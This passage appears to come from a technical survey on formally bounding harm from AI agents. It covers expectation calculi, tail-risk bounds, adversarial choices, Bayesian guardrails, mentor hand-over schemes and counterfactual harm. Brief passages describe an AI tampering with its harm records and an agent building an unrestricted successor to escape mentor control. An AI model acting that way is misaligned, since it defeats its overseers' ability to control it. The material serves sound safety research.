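If one agent does harm 1 in every run and another does harm 1,000,000 with probability 0.000001 and otherwise none, both have expected harm 1, so no limit on expected harm can distinguish them. A different postexpectation can distinguish them. The expected value of harm² is 1 for the first agent and 1,000,000 for the second, and the probability of harm above 1,000 is 0 for the first and 0.000001 for the second.

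Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, also separates them. It is 0 for the first agent and 999,999 for the second. However, no single postexpectation f gives the variance of every program, because f depends only on the final state of one run, and the distance from the mean also depends on what happens in other runs. For example, a program that always ends with harm 0 has variance 0, and so does a program that always ends with harm 2, so f would have to be 0 in both final states. If a third program tosses a fair coin to decide which of these two to run, the rule for probabilistic choice gives ½ · 0 + ½ · 0 = 0. But its harm is 0 or 2 with a mean of 1, so its variance is 1.

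Two preexpectations are enough to compute the variance of the harm, which equals wp(C, harm²) − wp(C, harm)². Schröer and Katoen illustrate this with a server that repeats a database call until it succeeds. Each call takes one second and succeeds with probability 1/2. A second version spends half a second setting up a cache, after which each call succeeds with probability 2/3. Both versions take 2 seconds on average, but the one with the cache is more predictable. The expected squares of the running times are 6 and 4.75, so the variance is 2 without the cache and 0.75 with it.

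In this example, time accumulates through reward statements, so no variable holds the final total to be squared. Schröer and Katoen therefore let τ hold the total so far and replace `reward a` with a reward of (τ + a)² − τ². These increments add up to the square of the total. The same method works for any function that never decreases as the total grows, including the function that is 1 if the total has reached N and 0 otherwise.

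A more general approach is to reason about hyperproperties, which are properties of many runs taken together. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) is a logic for hyperproperties, and *Quantitative Weakest Hyper Pre* (Zhang, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a backward calculus for quantities. This calculus starts from a distribution over initial states instead of one state, and the quantity of interest can depend on the whole distribution of outcomes. It can therefore handle variance without special treatment, and the coin toss above is no longer a counterexample.

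For safety, variance has the drawback that it also penalizes runs with unusually *little* harm. A measure that looks only at bad outcomes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst cases, for instance the worst 1%. An upper bound on it follows from the expected excess over a threshold t, which is an ordinary preexpectation:

mean of the worst 1% ≤ t + 100 · wp(C, max(harm − t, 0)).

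For any threshold t, harm in every run that stops is at most t plus the excess over t. The average harm in the worst 1% of cases is therefore at most t plus 100 times the expected excess, because those cases contribute no more than the total expected excess, and averaging over them divides their contribution by 0.01. One can choose the t that makes this bound smallest.

For the agent that always causes harm of 1, the threshold t = 1 leaves no excess, so the bound is 1. For the agent that rarely causes a disaster, t = 0 gives an expected excess of 1 and a bound of 100. Both bounds are exact. In the second case, all of the expected harm comes from the worst 1% of cases.

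The choice of threshold t can greatly change the bound on the mean of the slowest 1%. Suppose the database call succeeds with probability 0.1 and so takes 10 seconds on average. Schröer and Katoen show that the expected excess over t seconds is 0.9^t/0.1. For t = 10, this is about 3.49 seconds, which gives a bound of about 359 seconds. With t = 44, the bound is 53.7 seconds, which is the exact mean.

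The percentage of worst cases that a tail-risk requirement averages over also matters. A harm of 100 with probability 0.01 has a mean of 100 in the worst 1% of cases, and so does a harm of 1,000,000 with probability one in a million. In the worst one-millionth of cases, the means are 100 and 1,000,000. A tail-risk requirement therefore needs a very small percentage to distinguish catastrophes from smaller, more likely harms.

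### A language for preexpectations

So far an expectation could be any function from states to non-negative numbers, but a verification tool needs a formula it can store and manipulate. For programs without loops, the rules give one directly. A loop's preexpectation, however, is defined as a limit, and it is not obvious that a single formula can express it. If no formula could, a true bound on harm could be unprovable because nobody could write down the quantity it refers to.

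Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2020), in *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs*, proved that a fairly simple language is enough. Its formulas combine arithmetic on the program variables, conditions in square brackets, sums, certain products, and two quantifiers, sup and inf, which correspond to "there exists" and "for all" in ordinary logic. The formula "sup x: f" is the least upper bound of f over all values of x, and "inf x: f" is the greatest lower bound. For example, "sup x: [x · x < 2] · x" equals √2, even though the variables take only rational values.

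The theorem states that if f is in the formula language, then so is wp(C, f), for every probabilistic program C in the programming language of the previous sections. A formula language containing only 0 also has this property, since the expected value of 0 is always 0. The result is interesting because the formula language also covers the probabilities and expected values that people want to verify, some of which are irrational. For example, one program that uses only rational probabilities stops with probability (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618.

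The proof treats a run of a loop as a finite sequence of states. The loop's preexpectation is the supremum, over all lengths k, of a sum with one term for each sequence of k states. Each term is the product of the sequence's step probabilities and the value of f in its last state. This sum is hard to write as a formula because the number of terms varies, while a formula has a fixed size.

Batz and colleagues express long sums with a method that Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931. A single natural number can encode a finite sequence, and a fixed arithmetic formula can check whether the i-th entry of that sequence is m. For each sum, they encode the sequence of partial sums. The formula checks that each entry equals the previous entry plus the next term, and returns the last entry. A quantifier ranges over all code numbers, so the formula stays the same size however many terms there are.

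The terms can be irrational, but the encoded entries are rational. The proof therefore represents each real number by its Dedekind cut, the set of rational numbers below it. The sum of several reals is the least upper bound of all sums of rationals chosen from their cuts.

The resulting formulas are enormous. The paper works through this loop, with x as the postexpectation:

```
while (c = 1) {
    { c := 0 } [1/2] { c := 1 };
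    x := x + 1
}
```

The general construction produces a formula with nested sums and products over code numbers, which the paper does not write out in full. The short formula x + [c = 1] · 2 has the same value as that formula in every state. The theorem guarantees that a formula exists, but someone still has to find one that is short enough to use.

The word "relative" in the title refers to a condition on the theorem. To verify wp(C, f) ≤ g, one constructs a formula h for the left-hand side and then shows that h ≤ g. The system can derive every true bound provided that something settles this last inequality. The difficulty therefore remains in arithmetic, since the language contains all of ordinary arithmetic and no algorithm can settle such inequalities in every case. Stephen Cook's 1978 completeness result for Hoare logic has the same condition.

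It also leaves out several kinds of program discussed above. Schröer and Katoen conjecture that the language can be extended to reward statements, which would cover harm accumulated in endless runs. Random values from a continuous range, such as sensor errors, lead to integrals. *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (2025) replaces these with sums over N equal slices of the range, with one version for lower bounds and another for upper bounds.

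A third gap concerns choices with no stated probabilities. Batz and colleagues consider it unclear how to include even choices between two options in their encoding. For loop-free programs with linear arithmetic, *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) does construct explicit formulas for the highest and lowest expected values, including when a choice has infinitely many options.

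## Unknown environments, adversaries and uncertain models

The world models so far assign a probability to every event, but nobody can justify a probability for some events, such as what an attacker will try or when a user will open the record that an agent is repairing. McIver and Morgan's calculus handles these events with the statement `{ C1 } □ { C2 }`, which runs either C1 or C2 without a stated probability. A bound must hold whichever one runs.

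### The highest and lowest expected harm

A program with such choices no longer has a single expected harm, but it has a highest and a lowest one. Each comes from its own version of the calculus, and the two versions differ only in the rule for □:

| Version | Weakest preexpectation of f for `{ C1 } □ { C2 }` |
|---|---|
| Highest | the larger of wp(C1, f) and wp(C2, f) |
| Lowest | the smaller of wp(C1, f) and wp(C2, f) |

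The literature calls the lower version "demonic" and the higher one "angelic". These names suit a postexpectation that measures something desirable, which a hostile environment would minimize. When the postexpectation measures harm, a hostile environment maximizes it, so the worst case needs the "angelic" rule, and the "demonic" rule would give the best case. From here on, a demonic choice always means the worst one for the requirement.

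Suppose each attempt the maintenance agent makes under policy A damages a record with probability 0.02 if the database is quiet and 0.08 if it is busy. Nobody knows when it is busy, so the loop body begins with `{ busy := 1 } □ { busy := 0 }`. The invariant harm + c · [done = 0] now passes the check if 0.08 + 0.2c ≤ c, so the highest expected harm is 0.1. The lowest is 0.025, as before. The bound of 0.1 also holds if the database is busy with some unknown probability, because an average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one.

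### Markov decision processes

Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Total Expected Rewards in Markov Decision Processes as Least Fixed Points*, proved that both versions calculate what they should. They compared the rules with a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a system that combines random choices with choices of unknown probability. An MDP with rewards consists of:

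- a countable set of states;
- a finite set of actions, at least one of which is available in each state;
- a probability distribution over the next state, for each state and available action;
- a non-negative reward for each state, possibly infinite, which the process collects on entering it.

A scheduler is a function that picks the next action based on the sequence of states visited so far. Under a given scheduler, every path has a probability, so the total reward has an expected value. The maximal expected reward is the least upper bound of these values over all schedulers, and the minimal expected reward is their greatest lower bound.

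A program can be turned into an MDP in which each state pairs the values of the variables with the code that still has to run. A □ statement offers two actions, and every other statement offers one. When the program stops, the reward (which here means harm) is the value of the postexpectation. By the theorem, the higher version of wp equals the maximal expected reward and the lower version equals the minimal one, for every program and postexpectation.

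A scheduler settles all choices in advance and the paths then run forwards, while the wp rules work backwards through the program and settle each choice when they reach it. Bellman's equation connects the two. It sets the value of a state to that state's reward plus the largest (or smallest) average value of the next state over all available actions. Batz and colleagues show that the maximal and minimal expected rewards are the least solutions of the corresponding versions of this equation, even if some values are infinite. Earlier theorems assumed finite values, so using them would have required first proving that the expected harm is finite.

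The worst case may be a limit that no scheduler reaches. Suppose an attacker can strike or wait at each step, and a strike in step n destroys n records and ends the program. The highest expected harm is infinite, because waiting longer always allows more damage. But any attacker with a fixed plan destroys a finite number of records, and one who waits forever destroys none. Some scheduler always attains the lowest expected harm, however.

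### The order of choices

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which of two copies of a database to work on. The users also pick a copy, and the agent damages a record if the picks match. The harm function is [guess = coin].

```
{ coin := 0 } [1/2] { coin := 1 };
{ guess := 0 } □ { guess := 1 }
```

We work backwards from the second line, which gives the larger of [0 = coin] and [1 = coin]. One of them is always 1, so the highest expected harm is 1. If the two lines swap places, the coin toss comes last and gives ½ · [guess = 0] + ½ · [guess = 1]. This equals ½ for either guess, so the highest expected harm is ½.

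A harm probability of 1 is correct for an attacker who watches the agent before choosing. For users who cannot see the coin, the true probability is ½ in both programs. The rule for □ takes the larger value separately in each state, so the choice can depend on every variable, including those the environment cannot observe. Swapping the lines solves the problem here, but not in a loop where the environment acts again after each toss.

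### Adversaries with limited information

*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) develops a logic for oblivious adversaries, which fix their choices before the program makes any random choices. It represents the adversary as an infinite tape of numbers. Each □ statement reads the next number on the tape to decide which branch to run, and a proof has to hold for every tape. Both orders of the coin program then give ½.

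One example is a cache that holds one of two memory pages. In each round the adversary requests a page. If the cache holds the other one, the program counts a miss and puts a random page in the cache. An adaptive adversary, which can see the cache, forces a miss in every round. Against an oblivious adversary, the probability of n misses in n rounds is 1/2ⁿ. An oblivious adversary can still do better than chance by alternating between the two pages, which produces a miss in about two-thirds of the rounds in the long run. This works because a page stays in the cache after a hit, so the next request, for the other page, is a miss.

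Even a fixed tape can end up matching a coin toss:

```
{ x := 0 } [1/2] { x := 1 };
if (x = 0) { { y := 0 } □ { y := 1 } } else { skip };
{ z := 0 } □ { z := 1 }
```

Take a tape that begins with 1, 0. If x is 1, the program skips the choice of y, and the last line reads the 1. If x is 0, the choice of y uses up the 1, and the last line reads the 0. So z always equals x, although the adversary never saw x.

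The logic therefore tracks which random values have leaked. A proof can treat later choices as independent of a value only if the value is private, meaning that it is independent of the program's position on the tape. Leaks can be partial. In one program, x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the position on the tape reveals only whether x is at most 2. The adversary can then guess x with probability 2/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1 = 2/3, compared with 1/3 without the leak and 1 for an adaptive adversary.

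Chen and colleagues also prove that an adaptive adversary can bring about anything that an oblivious one can. An upper bound from the standard rule therefore also holds for an oblivious adversary, though it may be higher than necessary. But a bound that assumes an oblivious adversary can be false if the attacker observes the random choices.

*Elton* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) treats the adversary as unknown code that the program calls. The code's type (the kinds of input it takes and output it returns) limits which data it can access. In one example, the program draws a secret from N + 1 equally likely numbers and calls the adversary, which receives no input and returns a guess. The guess is right with probability at most 1/(N + 1), whether the program calls the adversary before or after the draw.

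The bound is harder to prove if the draw comes first. In Eris, the logic that Elton extends, a proof starts with an error budget, here 1/(N + 1), and can spend it at the draw to rule out one value. If the adversary has already guessed, that value is the guess. Otherwise nobody knows yet which value to rule out. Elton solves this by leaving the secret as a symbol until the program needs its value for the comparison, and Li and colleagues prove that this delay does not change the results. (One could also prove the two orders equivalent, but that takes a second logic for pairs of programs.)

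In another example, the adversary can toss a hidden coin again or turn it over as often as it likes, but it cannot bias the result. If it could see the coin, it could force heads by turning the coin over whenever it showed tails.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The place of a choice also matters when the unknown is a fact about the world and there is no opponent. Take the busy or quiet database again, with policy A:

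| Kind of uncertainty | Added statement | Place | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour inside one world model | `{ busy := 1 } [0.1] { busy := 0 }` | inside the loop | 0.0325 |
| Probability distribution over two world models | `{ busy := 1 } [0.1] { busy := 0 }` | before the loop | 0.0325 |
| Set of two world models without weights | `{ busy := 1 } □ { busy := 0 }` | before the loop | at most 0.1 |

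In the first row, the load can change between attempts. Each attempt damages a record with probability 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.026, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.0325. In the second row, the load stays the same, and the weighted average of the two models is also 0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0325.

Although these two numbers agree, the risks differ. Suppose the agent does 100 jobs on the same database. If the load changes at random, the agent damages about 3 records. If the load is fixed, the agent damages about 10 records with probability 0.1 and about 2 or 3 otherwise. Observations also matter more when the load is fixed. If the first attempt damages a record, the probability that the database is busy rises from 0.1 to 0.008/0.026, or about 0.31, and the expected harm of the next job rises to 0.048. With a randomly changing load, the expected harm stays at 0.0325.

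A bound over a set of models needs no weights, but the worst model alone determines it. Adding a far-fetched model in which every attempt damages a record would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1.25. With a distribution over models, adding the same model with a weight of 0.0001 would raise the bound by only about 0.0001, but the reliability of that bound depends on how accurate the weights are.

A □ inside the loop allows the environment to switch models between attempts, which can raise the bound. Suppose the agent alternates between methods a and b. In one model, a has a damage probability of 0.08 and b has one of 0.02, and in the other model these values are swapped. The worse of the two fixed models gives an expected harm of 0.0875. If the environment can switch models before every attempt, the bound is 0.1. Dalrymple and colleagues' world models return a set of distributions at every step,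 so they correspond to a choice inside the loop.

### A bound when the true model is unknown

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, combine weights with a worst case. Their guardrail uses the weights to decide which world models are plausible, and rejects an action if any plausible model gives it too high a probability of harm. The bound behind it rests on these assumptions:

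- There is a countable list of world models, and the true one is on it with a prior weight w above zero.
- The weights follow Bayes' rule exactly. After each observation, a model's weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data so far.
- Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each model gives its probability for any proposed action.

The observations do not have to be independent. Let δ be a failure probability and α a number below δw. We rank the models by their current weight and keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability among the kept models is at least the true harm probability at all times and for every action.

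The proof uses the same idea as a loop invariant. If the data come from the true model, 1 divided by that model's weight does not rise on average. It starts at 1/w, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δw) is at most δ. If it never does, the true model's weight stays above δw, and so above α. Since the weights add up to 1, the true model then always passes the test.

For a small example, take four models with equal prior weights of 0.25, and suppose the data have changed the weights as follows:

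| Model | Current weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The weighted average is about 0.017. For δ = 0.05, α can be just under 0.0125, which excludes model 4, so the bound is 0.05. For δ = 0.01, α has to be below 0.0025, so model 4 remains included and the bound rises to 0.9.

A designer cannot avoid this by allowing a large δ, because if the guardrail accepts actions with a bound of up to c, the probability that it accepts the next action and harm follows can be as high as c + δ. A target of one in a million therefore requires δ below one in a million, and α below a millionth of the true model's prior weight. Nobody knows which model is true, so the designer also needs a lower limit on that weight.

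Bengio and colleagues also prove two simpler bounds. The first avoids the ranking by multiplying each model's weight by its harm probability and dividing the largest product by δw. In the example this gives 0.72 for δ = 0.05 and 3.6 for δ = 0.01, which is no limit on a probability because it is above 1. The second applies to independent observations from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the model with the largest product gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much data is needed.

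They tested the guardrail on a game with ten actions and up to 25 rounds, in which a reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. Ten hidden bits determine the average rewards, so there are 1,024 possible settings. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely exploded but earned little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that uses the weighted average. With equal prior weights, the guarantee for δ = 0.05 requires α below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

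Even a guardrail with access to the true model allowed many explosions when its limit on explosion risk was 0.1 per action. If every action carries that risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 rounds is about 0.93.

Keeping several models can also help a guardrail prevent tampering with the records of harm. As long as those records are accurate, a model that predicts harm and one that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well, so both are likely to stay in the set if α is small enough. If the model that predicts harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

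### Work since 2024

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that keeps a Bayesian distribution over competing explanations, since relying on a single one can lead to overconfident predictions of safety. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a guardrail. It uses a trained predictor that approximates the weighted average over models, rather than looking for the worst plausible model. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm, by a set amount compared with giving no answer. For small probabilities this limits relative risk, so a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts almost the same as a rise from 0.01 to 0.02.

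Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and the second is the most that training can multiply this share. The 2026 paper argues that the first factor is tiny because a dangerous predictor has to make many coordinated errors, and that the second is small because training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. The strength of the guarantee depends on both arguments. The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian distribution rather than the real world, so it does not cover hazards that are not evident from the data.

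The 2024 paper suggested that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help with the excessive caution, and Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, analysed an agent with such mentors. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future value falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability r to receiving −L forever, that value is at most 1 − (L + 1)r, so when L = 999, a probability of 0.002 is enough to make the agent hand over control.

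The prior includes environments that behave normally until some event E first happens and give a reward of −L from then on. It gives these environments more weight if E is easy to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E and C is a constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. They also prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, while handing over control less and less often.

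Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L the guarantee requires, and a larger L makes the agent more cautious. The guarantee also applies to good events, so it can block a harmless result that no mentor could have achieved. The ideal agent is not computable, and its prior has to include the true environment, as in the 2024 bound. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

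## What the difference between two policies can mean

The bounds so far each concern a single policy. But developers often replace one policy with another, and they may want to guarantee that the new one is not much worse. Suppose the maintenance agent's developer wants to switch it from policy B, with an expected harm of 0.00625, to policy A, with an expected harm of 0.025. There are several ways to measure the change, and they can give very different results.

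### Comparing the outcomes

The difference in expected harm is 0.025 − 0.00625 = 0.01875 records per job. As with net harm, an upper bound on this difference requires an upper bound on A's expected harm and a lower bound on B's. The difference can be 0 even when one policy risks rare disasters and the other does not, as in the earlier example.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. For the number of damaged records, the event that best separates A from B is "at least one damaged record". Its probability is about 0.0249 under A and 0.0062 under B, so the distance is about 0.0186. The distance depends on which variables count as part of the outcome. The final state also includes `method`, which is always a under A and b under B, so the distance between complete final states is 1, the maximum.

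Kantorovich distance also reflects how far apart the outcomes are, and its definition uses couplings. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution over pairs whose first members follow one distribution and whose second members follow the other. Hsu (2017), in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, describes three couplings of two fair coins. The coins can always match, always differ, or land independently, and in all three cases each coin on its own is fair.

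Given a distance between outcomes, the Kantorovich distance is the smallest average distance between paired outcomes over all couplings. If we measure distance by the difference in the number of damaged records, the Kantorovich distance between A and B is 0.01875. One coupling that achieves this uses the same random numbers for both policies, so that A damages a record whenever B does. If the distance is instead 1 for any two different outcomes and 0 for equal ones, the Kantorovich distance equals the total variation distance.

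One can also require that no event be more than K times as likely under the new policy as under the old. Differential privacy, covered later, uses limits of this kind. No K works for the switch from B to A. Policy A is about 4 times as likely as B to damage at least one record and about 16 times as likely to damage at least two, and this ratio grows without bound as the number of records increases.

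### Which limits imply others

| Known limit | What follows | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| No event is more than K times as likely | Total variation distance is at most 1 − 1/K | An event with new probability x had old probability at least x/K, so the difference is at most x · (1 − 1/K) |
| No event is more than K times as likely | Expected harm is at most K times as high | Each outcome's contribution to the average grows by a factor of at most K |
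| Total variation distance is at most t, and no two outcomes are more than H apart | Kantorovich distance is at most H · t | Some coupling makes the outcomes equal except with probability t |
| Kantorovich distance is at most k, and outcomes are at least as far apart as their harms | Expected harm rises by at most k | In every coupling, the average difference in harm is at most the average distance |

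None of these implications works in reverse. Policies A and B have a small total variation distance but no limit K. A policy that always causes harm of 1 has the same expected harm as one that causes harm of 0 or 2 with equal probability, but their Kantorovich distance is 1. No K works for them either, because "harm is exactly 1" has probability 1 under the first policy and 0 under the second. If one policy always causes harm of 0 and another always causes harm of 0.001, their Kantorovich distance is 0.001, but their total variation distance is 1.

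The cap H in the third row is essential. If the new policy destroys a billion records with probability one in a million and otherwise acts like the old one, the total variation distance is at most one in a million, but expected harm rises by about 1,000 records.

### The same outcomes, paired differently

Counterfactual harm is the expected amount by which a policy does worse than an alternative would have done in the same circumstances. It equals the expected value of max(0, h₁ − h₂), where h₁ is the harm the policy causes and h₂ is the harm the alternative would have caused.

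Suppose a database has two copies, and one policy works on the first copy while the other works on the second. In either case a faulty disk destroys one record with probability 1/2. The two policies have the same distribution of harm, so the difference in expected harm is 0, both distances are 0, and no event is more likely under one policy than under the other. But the counterfactual harm of the first policy relative to the second depends on the disks:

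| Disks | Pairing of outcomes | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies are on the same disk | identical | 0 |
| Each copy has its own disk, and faults are independent | independent | 1/4 |
| Each copy has its own disk, and exactly one is faulty | opposite | 1/2 |

In the second row, the first policy destroys a record with probability 1/2, and in half of those cases the other policy would have destroyed none.

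Testing each policy separately would give the same statistics in all three cases, so finding the counterfactual harm requires a causal model, which describes what each action would lead to given the same background facts. A probabilistic program can serve as a causal model if it first draws the background facts (here, which disks are faulty) and then runs both policies on them. The Kantorovich distance can be computed without a causal model because it is a minimum over all pairings, including pairings that never occur.

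For every pairing, counterfactual harm is at least the difference in expected harm, because max(0, h₁ − h₂) is never less than h₁ − h₂. It is also always at most the policy's own expected harm, because h₂ is never negative. For the switch from B to A, it therefore lies between 0.01875 and 0.025. When harm is rare, an ordinary bound on expected harm may be enough, even if nobody knows the right pairing.

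### Two accounts of harm

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) proposed that AI systems should consider this quantity, which they measured as a loss of utility relative to a default action. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

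Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have survived without it, so its counterfactual harm relative to no treatment is 0. Treatment 2's harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, assuming that a fatal allergy to it is independent of whether the patient would have recovered untreated. If the allergy occurred only in patients who would have died untreated, the harm would be 0, but the survival rate would be the same.

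Richens and colleagues suggest maximizing expected utility minus λ times counterfactual harm, where λ is the extra weight on harm. They also prove that no objective that depends only on actions and outcomes can reliably avoid needless harm. The proof constructs two environments that have the same outcome statistics but differ in which of two equally useful actions is more harmful. Such an objective has to rank the actions the same way in both environments, so it allows the more harmful action in one of them. This result applies to the harm functions in the previous sections, which depend only on actions and outcomes.

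*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, roughly the level a person can expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. (The definition of a harmful event by Dalrymple and colleagues has the same two parts.) The paper's notion of causation also covers cases in which something else would have done the damage anyway, so a fatal heart attack harms a man even if a cannonball would have killed him just afterward.

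*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same authors, measures harm as the shortfall from the default utility or from the best alternative outcome, whichever is smaller. With a cure as the default, the harm is 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 2. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, including those of patients the disease would have killed later. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients, four-fifths of whom would have survived with treatment 2.

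### The choice of baseline

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare an action with. Policy A has a counterfactual harm of 0 relative to itself. Relative to doing nothing, its counterfactual harm is 0.025 if an untouched database loses no records, but about 0.0001 if an untouched database would have lost one record anyway, because then only a second damaged record makes things worse.

Beckers and colleagues object that if inaction is the baseline, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so no treatment would be better than treatment 2. That follows if the doctor's only aim is to minimize harm. Under Richens and colleagues' rule, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the doctor would withhold treatment 2 only if λ were above 3.

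Using a default policy, such as a clinical guideline, as the baseline avoids favoring neglect. But then a doctor who follows the guideline does no harm by definition, even if the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that a score of 0 means only that an action is no worse than itself. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, they would compare it with no treatment. Using a trusted policy B as the baseline has the same limitation. A small counterfactual harm relative to B would show that the new policy adds little harm, but not that B was safe.

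A default utility can also give odd results. In an example from Richens et al., Alice steals money from Bob, and a colleague then gives him the same amount. If the default is what Bob had at the start, the theft does not count as harm, because he ends up no worse off than he started.

The difference also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, while its driver would need 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence, injuring him. He would have been hurt more if it had done nothing, but he argues that it could have alerted him and that he could then have avoided both crashes. Beckers and colleagues do not decide who is right, but they trace the disagreement to whether the causal model includes the alert as an option.

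### Objections to counterfactual harm

Giving extra weight to counterfactual harm can lead to rejecting the safer of two options. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, compare a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the outcomes are independent, switching to the second gun saves a player who would have died in 6 cases out of 42 and kills a player who would have survived in 5. If each death caused by the switch counts twice as much as a life saved, the weighted harm is 10 and the benefit is 6, which favors keeping the more dangerous gun.

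They solve this by treating the spin of the cylinder as part of the action. Each gun then has a survival probability, and switching guns raises it by 1/42 for everyone. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes that fail with the same probabilities, 1/6 and 1/7, but in patients with different genetic conditions. Switching antidotes would kill particular patients whom the old one would have saved, so they keep the original comparison in this case.

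The same distinction applies to the two copies of the database on separate disks. If the faults already exist when the agent chooses a copy, the counterfactual harm is 1/4. If each disk fails at random during the job, Gelman and Mikhaeil's method gives 0. Not everyone would accept the 0, since *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) drops the assumption that hidden factors determine every outcome but still treats the two roulette outcomes as independent.

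*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends extra weight on harm by applying the roulette numbers to a decision about bail. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 would under cash bail. Choosing release no longer seems absurd. However, a harm function that included the burden of bail could favor release without any counterfactuals. When the outcome is death, a policy that gives harm extra weight will generally lead to more deaths than one chosen by expected outcomes alone, as *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out.

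Another objection is that pairwise comparisons can go in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, consider three options for a tuberculosis patient, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

| Option | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 or 5, with probability 1/2 each |
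| Weak antibiotics | 3 with probability 5/6, 6 with probability 1/6 |

However one pairs the outcomes, at most half of patients do worse with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at most half do worse with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A doctor who switches whenever the new option leaves at most half of patients worse off would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

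Sawant and Stensrud conclude that doctors should compare expected utilities instead, which here are all 3.5 if utility equals rank. But their example counts how many patients do worse, not how much worse they do. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines these two measures separately, as "harm rate" and "harm value". The circle does not arise when the measure uses amounts and weights harm and benefit equally. The counterfactual harm of X relative to Y, minus that of Y relative to X, is then the difference in their expected harm, which always gives a consistent ranking.

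## Proving a bound on the difference by pairing two runs

Subtracting a lower bound on policy B's expected harm from an upper bound on policy A's limits how much more harm A does in expectation, but lower bounds are hard to prove for loops. Pairing the runs of the two policies avoids the need for a lower bound. Wherever both programs make a random choice, the proof specifies how to pair the outcomes in one run with those in the other, and these pairings together define a coupling of the final states. For any coupling, the average gap between the paired harms is at least the difference in expected harm, so an upper bound on the average gap also bounds the difference.

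### Probabilistic relational Hoare logic

Gilles Barthe, Benjamin Grégoire and Santiago Zanella Béguelin published probabilistic relational Hoare logic (pRHL) in 2009 as a way to check cryptographic proofs. A pRHL judgment relates two programs. Its precondition and postcondition are yes-or-no statements about a pair of states, one from each program. The judgment is valid if, for every pair of starting states that satisfies the precondition, the final states have a coupling in which every possible pair satisfies the postcondition.

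The proof involves probability only where both programs draw a random value, and the rest is ordinary reasoning about states. At each pair of draws, the prover must give a one-to-one matching between the possible values of the two draws, and from then on treats matched values as if they had occurred together.

Whether a proof works can depend on how the random choices in the two runs are matched. *Relational reasoning via probabilistic coupling* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2015) compares two walkers who start an even number of steps apart on a line and move left or right by coin toss. If both walkers get the same tosses, they always stay the same distance apart. If they get opposite tosses until they meet and the same tosses afterwards, the total variation distance between their positions is at most the probability that they have not met yet. For walkers who start two steps apart, this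 probability is about 0.08 after 100 steps.

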